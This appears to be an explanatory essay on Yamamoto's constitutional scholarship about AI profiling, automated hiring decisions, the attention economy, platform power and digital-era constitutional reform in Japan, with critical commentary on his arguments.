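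The bodies that reject X are all private, so X cannot simply sue them under the constitution. In the preface to "AI and the Constitution", Yamamoto complains that the Japanese public associates the constitution mainly with Article 9, which renounces war, and with disputes over amendment. People also learn that a constitution exists to restrain the state. Yamamoto considers this only half right, because he thinks a constitution also obliges the state to uphold constitutional principles in economic markets.

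The claim resembles the German theory of protective duties that Koyama advocates. In X's case, it would require the legislature to address secret scoring rather than leave hiring entirely to companies. As an administrative lawyer, Yokota finds this useful because the statutes she studies can then count as ways of carrying out the constitution. Yamamoto says that law should restrain efficiency "in moderation", which rules out both doing nothing and banning profiling but leaves the legislature many options in between.

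In the 2017 slides, Yamamoto proposed that law and policy should designate information that AI systems must not use, even if this made them less accurate. He also suggested "algorithmic affirmative action", which presumably means adjusting a system to offset the disadvantages of certain groups, and procedures for contesting decisions. He ended his list of remedies by asking whether Japan needed a constitutional amendment, but did not answer.

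In the book he added ways to help people manage their own data. Competition law could restrain dominant platforms that collect too much, and a right to data portability would let people move their data to a different company. He also discussed "information banks", which would hold people's data and follow their preferences in deciding who could see it. He later had some influence on the idea of information banks. His Internet Governance Forum profile lists him on an MIC committee for an "Accreditation Scheme for Information Agency", apparently a translation of the Japanese scheme for certifying these banks, and on the ministry's AI Governance Committee.

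Yamamoto especially admired the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people object to certain uses of their data, including profiling, and gives them a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. He read these rules as requiring a "centaur" model, in which humans and AI make up for each other's weaknesses. This would give X someone to appeal to, but it would help only if that person were willing to overrule the software. Yamamoto warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's judgment too readily.

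### Yokota's review and the case for impersonal decisions

Yokota described "AI and the Constitution" as a specialist book presented as a popular one. She liked that it avoided both hype and alarm, and thought it set out how public law should approach AI. She was less hopeful about remedies for individuals, which the book shows to be very difficult. She also identified a second "black box". When a public office uses AI, the official may understand the system's explanation but be unable to pass it on to the applicant who wants to challenge the decision.

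The sharpest objection came from a study group on local government that discussed the book with Yokota. Some members asked whether software might be better than human judgment where a statute already fixes the conditions for a decision, because it would leave officials less room to be arbitrary. Yokota replied that numbers can miss circumstances that the law requires officials to consider. She acknowledged that someone could build a system that considers those circumstances too, but according to the book, it would still miss people who leave little data behind.

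That reply does not fully meet the objection. Human officials overlook people as well, and an office can test software on thousands of past cases more easily than it can test an official. Yokota saw that this also affects the European right that Yamamoto admired, and she asked whether that right is meant to make someone responsible, to keep decisions understandable, or to ensure that humans are judged by humans. If it is meant only to keep decisions understandable, a well-explained automated decision might be enough. Yamamoto's argument about treating people as individuals seems to need more than that, but he would then have to show that human decision-makers treat people that way.

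The group also found the book's constitutional ideals remote from Japanese life and heavily influenced by American debates. Yokota wondered whether the public would accept the constitutional idea of fairness. People tend to support protections for minorities when they can imagine needing them, and she feared that personalised services would make it harder for people to imagine one another's lives. She still concluded that arguments about values would become more important as AI spread.

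The Japan Association of New Economy (2018), a business federation, commented on the same MIC conference's draft report in *「AIネットワーク社会推進会議 報告書 2018（案）」に対する意見*. It put Japan's AI market at about 250 billion yen, while Amazon alone was spending about 2.5 trillion yen a year on research and development, much of it related to AI. The federation was complaining about investment, not responding to Yamamoto, but its complaint suggests why companies might resist new duties to explain or review their decisions. Yamamoto accepted that respect for individuals costs money, but his slides don't include an estimate.

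### The NEC project

Yamamoto also led a research project at KGRI with the electronics company NEC on "Human Rights by Design", which meant building privacy, non-discrimination and individual autonomy into AI systems from the start. The team was to produce a checklist for businesses. KGRI's page for 2019, *Review of Check Point List on Implementation of "Human Rights-By-Design" in Society*, lists seventeen members, mostly lawyers. At least four members besides Yamamoto had also written for "AI and the Constitution".

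The project started earlier than that page suggests, since *An assessment of the elements of "Human Rights by Design" in Society* lists it for 2018. Biometric Update (2018), a trade news site, reported that NEC had set up a division to apply the same idea to its AI and biometrics business. NEC announced principles on AI and human rights in April 2019.

The university project's contribution is unclear. KGRI's 2021 listing still described the checklist as an aim, and the team does not appear to have published one under its own name. In a presentation, NEC (2022) described check sheets for planning, developing and operating AI systems and named Keio as an academic partner. The sheets may draw on the work of Yamamoto's team, but NEC did not say so in the presentation.

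He has continued to pursue his interest in hiring at the X Dignity Center, where he belongs to a group on *Dignity and AI in Employment and Labor*. The group plans to make recommendations on AI in recruitment and personnel management, which European law now treats as high-risk. Its members include the chair and vice-chair of the People Analytics & HR Technology Association.

### Delegated decisions and generative AI

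More recently, Yamamoto has turned his attention to people who willingly let software decide for them. He discussed this with Seiji Nagai, an executive at the advertising company Dentsu, in Yamamoto and Nagai (2026), *Transcending the Dilemma of "Growth" and "Dignity"*. The dialogue first appeared as an online advertisement in September 2025. Nagai raised the view that nobody can sort through all the information now available, so following a personalised algorithm saves effort and leads to fewer mistakes.

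Yamamoto accepted that people would need "hybrid decision-making", with AI handling part of a judgment, but insisted that each person must decide how to divide the work. Otherwise, he argued, people would have no grounds for objecting when an algorithm decided for them in the name of what was best for society. He also thought that people could now have a private sphere only by deciding what to share, because staying in one's room no longer keeps others out when a phone is sending data from it.

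This argument suits someone choosing what to read better than it suits X, who never agreed to let software judge the application and is complaining about a choice the employer made. In the dialogue, Yamamoto was wary of media companies using viewing data to recommend content, but said they could be more flexible about using it to target advertisements. The pregnancy example in his 2017 book shows how revealing that kind of targeting can be, though he added that everything depends on context.

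In *Constitutional Law, "Faith", and Science*, a 2026 abstract for the Science Council, Yamamoto warned of a different problem with generative AI, "cognitive offloading", in which people hand their thinking over to it. He also feared that chatbots would enclose users in "ultimate filter bubbles" that offer emotional comfort in place of evidence. Unlike X, who wanted to make decisions but could not find out how to improve, these users may stop wanting to decide. Yamamoto therefore proposed that the law start from a picture of human beings as more vulnerable, which he calls "Autonomous Individual 2.0". The short abstract does not measure how common cognitive offloading is or explain how the law could protect such people without making more of their decisions for them.

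## Platforms, the attention economy and democracy

X, the rejected applicant in Yamamoto's 2017 slides, is harmed by software that organisations use to judge individuals. Social media companies use similar software to choose which news, videos and advertisements each user sees, so profiling also affects people who have never applied for anything. Yamamoto's later work is largely about this use of profiling and its effect on public debate.

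### The paradox of "hyper-individualism"

Koubundo published 『〈超個人主義〉の逆説』 ("The Paradox of 'Hyper-Individualism'") in November 2023. According to the National Diet Library's catalogue, its first part is about the "fiction" of individualism in a digital society and opens with a chapter on personalised environments. The publisher describes threats that do not look like an enemy, such as a "freedom" people receive in exchange for surveillance and profiling.

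Yamamoto seems to use "hyper-individualism" to mean the promise that technology can treat people according to their own characteristics, much more precisely than a general law or a mass-market product can. The paradox is that keeping this promise may weaken the individuals it is supposed to serve. He had already described the conflict in a short paper, Yamamoto (2017), *個人主義とセグメント主義の相剋* ("The Conflict between Individualism and Segmentism"). He accepted there that personalised advertising and health care appear to serve the principle of respect for individuals, but argued that personalisation through profiling conflicts with that principle in theory. "Segmentism" presumably means treating people as members of the statistical groups, or segments, into which profiling sorts them.

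Suppose a man of fifty follows a public health leaflet that gives everyone his age the same advice. He then installs an app that analyses his sleep, heart rate and shopping, and it advises him to give up running in the evenings. This advice fits him better than the leaflet's, but the app derived it from what happened to other people with similar data, so it has only moved him into a smaller group. It also suggested a decision before he had thought about what he wanted, and he may care more about running than about a slightly lower risk of illness.

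Doctors also reason from groups of patients, so people's loss of the chance to decide matters more than their being grouped. Joji Shishido, a constitutional scholar at the University of Tokyo, made a similar point in Kamei, Shishido and colleagues (2022), *憲法論3.0* ("Constitutional Debate 3.0"), a report by a study group at the think tank PHP Research Institute. He described an individual whom technology always anticipates, and admitted that such a person might be happier than people are now. But he thought that if comfort and efficiency took away most of people's chances to decide for themselves, society would no longer be centred on human beings.

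Shishido also pointed out that the older ideal of the autonomous individual had standardised how people lived and reduced their diversity. Personalised services may therefore help people whom the standard never suited. In the example, the man's freedom depends largely on whether he can see why the app gave its advice and can ignore it without penalty. He has much less freedom if his insurer raises his premium whenever he goes running.

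### How competition for attention shapes what people see

KADOKAWA published 『アテンション・エコノミーのジレンマ』 ("The Dilemma of the Attention Economy") in August 2024. The National Diet Library's catalogue lists dialogues with Manabu Shintani (an executive at the publisher Bungeishunjū), the media scholar Eijirō Mizutani, and Ryōji Mori, who discusses privacy and data protection. Yamamoto adds a commentary after the dialogues.

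He had explained the mechanism step by step two years earlier, in the chapter he wrote as a member of the PHP study group. He argued that the law of free expression took shape when people wanted more information than they could get, and protecting speakers made sense because it increased the supply. People now receive more information than they can read, much of it free and unrequested, and their time and attention have become scarce. In an attention economy, online services compete for this time and attention and earn money from them.

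To keep a user's attention, a service profiles the user's traits and moods from browsing records and selects content to match. Provocative material tends to hold attention, so it earns more. Yamamoto concluded that abuse and false stories spread because of how the services make money, so they would keep spreading even if nobody at the company wanted them to. He also described two effects on users, the "filter bubble", in which a person sees only what the software has selected, and the "echo chamber", in which people with similar views repeat them to one another until those views become more extreme. In his 2026 abstract for the Science Council, Yamamoto also connected the business model with a "crisis in science", a return to an "age of faith" and algorithmic "religious wars".

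The commercial part of this account is easier to support than the political part. In an experiment reported in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the services, as Yamamoto's account would predict, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. They also saw more material from untrustworthy sources, so switching off the ranking is not an obvious solution. The experiment was short, and it could not show how a whole society would change if everyone's feed changed.

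### Freedom to form a thought

In his thesis, Yamamoto considered basing genetic privacy on the freedom of thought in Article 19. He returned to the article in Kamei and colleagues for a different purpose. Lawyers have usually understood it to protect thoughts a person already holds, so the state may not punish people for their beliefs or make them reveal those beliefs. Yamamoto belongs to a smaller group of scholars who think it also protects the process by which people form their thoughts. He considered this process the new target, citing Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy accused of using psychological profiles to influence voters, and companies that study brain responses for marketing.

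He wanted four changes to the law:

- Companies that profile people's emotions or ways of thinking should have to be more open about it.
- Services whose algorithms use cognitive science to keep people engaged should disclose more about them and give users a choice.
- The law should ban "dark patterns", screen designs that use people's mental biases to steer them into bad purchases.
- It should also, in principle, ban political microtargeting, in which campaigns send different messages to people according to their profiles.

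Unlike the freedom to hold a belief, the freedom to form one cannot be absolute, because parents, teachers, preachers and novelists all influence how people think. Yamamoto therefore needs a test for improper influence. He cited the European Union's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which would have banned subliminal techniques that cause harm and systems that exploit the weaknesses of children or disabled people. These criteria work fairly well for hidden manipulation but are harder to apply to adults who know that a video service is designed to keep them watching and open it anyway.

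### The dilemma and the free-speech objection

The headings of Yamamoto's commentaries in the 2024 book suggest that the dilemma has two sides. One commentary contrasts the freedom to receive "navigation" with freedom from it. People need help to navigate so much information, but whoever helps them also influences where they go. The other describes the state's "appearance" in the information space as a difficult problem. A state may be the only body powerful enough to change how the largest services make money, yet freedom of expression exists largely to keep the state from controlling public debate.

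In the PHP chapter, Yamamoto argued that Japan should protect listeners' right to take in varied information on their own initiative. He drew on Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, who compares users to a captive audience and wants American law to put more weight on the state's duty to act. Yamamoto also thought that protecting listeners would help defend Japan against information campaigns by authoritarian states.

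Yamamoto and Fujio Toriumi, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, developed the idea of "information health" and published a joint proposal on it. Toriumi was invited to discuss the proposal at a university round table in October 2023, which was published as Kim, Shishido and colleagues (2023), *座談会「AIと法」*. People have information health when they take in a balanced variety of information and have some "immunity" to fake news, meaning they can judge it critically. Platforms could offer an information check-up, modelled on the medical check-ups common in Japan, that shows users what they have been seeing and which algorithm selected it. Users could also choose a different algorithm. In Yamamoto's view, the state has a constitutional duty to support these efforts "from the side".

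The United States Supreme Court has made a free-speech argument against a more direct role for the state. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms could remove or rank posts. The majority reasoned that compiling and ordering other people's speech can itself be expression, and that a government may not interfere with that expression to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. This reasoning applies to any law that would require platforms to show people a healthier mixture of posts.

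His 2022 chapter offers a partial reply. Following Wu and other American critics, he argued that freedom of expression is meant to support self-government, and that racists and authoritarians have turned it into a weapon against democracy. This argument gives the state a reason to act, but it doesn't prevent a government from calling its opponents' speech unhealthy. Information health offers better protection because users can inspect and change their own feeds, so officials do not have to judge individual posts. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a balanced variety before a check-up could measure it. The American court also did not settle the status of feeds that respond only to users' online behaviour, which are similar to the ones Yamamoto criticises.

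### Work on government panels

Yamamoto has also helped the state work out its role. By April 2022, according to the PHP report, he was a member of a study group on platform services at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and chaired a group on cross-border data transfers at the economy ministry. But in his chapter, he complained that the government's digital principles were almost entirely about procedures and infrastructure. He wrote that, viewed unkindly, attractive words such as "fairness" and "diversity" seemed to be ornaments.

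Later in 2022 he became chair of an MIC study group on digital literacy, which began meeting in November. In June 2023 the ministry published a roadmap based on the group's work. Literacy teaching suits his idea of information health because it tries to strengthen readers without restricting speakers. It also doesn't change how platforms make money.

He then chaired an MIC working group on the integrity of information online, part of a larger study group under Shishido that issued its final report in September 2024. The study group concluded that the platforms' voluntary efforts were not enough and that the government needed to consider legal measures, which went further than government support from the side. Many people took part, so the conclusions do not show what Yamamoto alone would have recommended. The ministry set up a successor group in October 2024.

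By August 2024 he was also chairing a study group on international data governance, run by the Digital Agency and the economy ministry. Japan promotes "Data Free Flow with Trust", a policy under which data should cross borders easily between countries that trust one another's protections. Yamamoto had argued in 2022 that Japan was making this harder by refusing to recognise a right to control one's own information, since European and Californian law give people much clearer rights over their data. He also thought such a right might encourage innovation, because people share data more readily when they trust whoever manages it.

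### Platforms and states as monsters

In 2025 KGRI published volumes of the series *Monsterizing Platform Power and Law*. Keio University's *KOARA(リポジトリ)収録論文等* lists a foreword by Yamamoto in Volumes 1, 2 and 4. He also wrote the first ten pages of Volume 1, *Platforms and States: How to Settle the Battle of Monsters*, and another thirteen-page piece. Volume 2 is about how to "tame" the monsters and Volume 4 about how to "engage" them. The word "battle" in Volume 1's title suggests that states are monsters too, which fits the argument he had made in Kamei and colleagues.

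There he relied on the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who thinks that a few technology companies now have geopolitical influence comparable to that of governments and exercise a kind of sovereignty online. The philosopher Luciano Floridi compares their conflict with states to the medieval struggle between the Catholic Church and the Holy Roman Emperor over who could appoint bishops. Yamamoto added that Meta had about 3.5 billion users and that Apple's annual sales were about as large as the gross domestic product of Israel or Hong Kong. This comparison overstates Apple's size, because sales include what the company pays its suppliers, whereas gross domestic product counts only the value that an economy adds.

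From this, Yamamoto concluded that some agreements between the government and a very large platform may affect people as much as treaties do. The Japanese constitution requires the Diet, the national parliament, to approve treaties because important international commitments affect people's lives and need democratic consent. He therefore thought that the cabinet should answer for negotiations over such agreements and that the Diet should be able to examine the results. He pointed to Denmark, which appointed an ambassador to technology companies in 2017, and to Ukraine, whose digital minister wrote to Apple's chief executive for help after the Russian invasion.

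Yamamoto intends democratic scrutiny to prevent platforms from capturing the state, the state from capturing platforms, and the two from quietly cooperating in what he calls an "invisible handshake". These dangers are also relevant to the free-speech objection. He recognises that a government could use a platform's power over speech for its own purposes, and he wants its dealings with platforms to be public.

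One of his remedies was a law on lobbying. The five largest American platforms spent nearly 70 million dollars on lobbying in Washington in 2021, a figure that is public because American law requires disclosure. Japan had no equivalent law. He also suggested assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to discuss digital policy, like those France had held on the environment and Ireland on its constitution. The assemblies would counterbalance the companies' influence and force officials to explain technical proposals in ordinary language.

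The comparison with states is limited because a platform has no army or territory, and a country's courts can fine it or order it to change its behaviour. Treating a company as a foreign power might also give it a status it does not deserve. But Yamamoto's case for disclosure does not depend on the comparison, since the public has good reason to know what any powerful company is asking ministers for.

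### Constitutional reform for a digital society

Yamamoto divides Japan's post-war constitutional debate into numbered versions. In version 1.0, people argued over whether to amend the articles on the emperor and the renunciation of war. In version 2.0, from the 1990s, they turned to how government works and to the ordinary statutes that fill the gaps in a very short constitution. He wants a version 3.0 about digital society. He cites the industrial revolution as a precedent, because it created private economic power on a new scale and led countries to add social rights to their twentieth-century constitutions and give the state a more active role. He thinks digital technology calls for a constitutional change at least as large.

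Yamamoto would first have Japan's data protection law treat the right to control one's own information as a basic right. If parliament moves too slowly, he thinks the country should consider writing the right into the constitution. He would also consider making the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, a constitutional body. The commission is formally independent, but many of its staff are on loan from ministries, and he doubted that it was independent in practice.

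Tomiyasu and Nakata, who had worked in the government office behind the 2021 reform of the data protection law, wrote in a commentary that the law does not mention the right because it was not an established concept and it was unclear how to reconcile it with freedom of expression. Yamamoto replied that most scholars agree on its core and that courts have to weigh rights case by case anyway. That is true, but a newspaper deciding whether to publish personal details would still have little idea how a court would weigh the competing rights.

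In December 2020 the Democratic Party for the People, an opposition party, proposed that Article 19 should protect thought and conscience "and their formation", and that the Diet should have a role in agreements between the state and platforms. Yamamoto found the wording of both proposals useful. He presented an amendment to Article 19 as an option if legislation made no progress.

He also wanted a digital subcommittee in the Diet's commissions on the constitution, partly to examine automated decisions by public bodies. As a warning, he cited Arkansas, which in 2016 began using an algorithm to decide which disabled and elderly people on public health insurance needed visits from a carer. More than half of the recipients were left worse off, and some could not get to food or a toilet. Officials said they did not know how the system worked, and its developer could not explain the decisions.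 A federal court ordered the state to stop. Yamamoto argued that in Japan such a system would raise problems under Article 14, on equality, and Article 31, from which lawyers derive a right to be given reasons and a chance to reply.

Yamamoto worried about local democracy for a different reason. Digital records make it easier to move from one town to another, which frees people from ties of place and family. Some American libertarians would go further and let towns compete for residents as companies compete for customers, without having to be democratic. He was unsure whether this would be a utopia or a dystopia. But he noted that the constitution guarantees local self-government, and that in 1963 the Supreme Court defined a local authority partly by its residents' sense of community.

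He preferred to use technology to involve residents in decisions. Barcelona let people propose and discuss items for its municipal plan on Decidim, an online platform that the Japanese city of Kakogawa has also adopted. About 120,000 people took part in Barcelona, a large number for a planning exercise but only 7.5 per cent of the population. The city included 1,467 of their 10,860 proposals in the plan.
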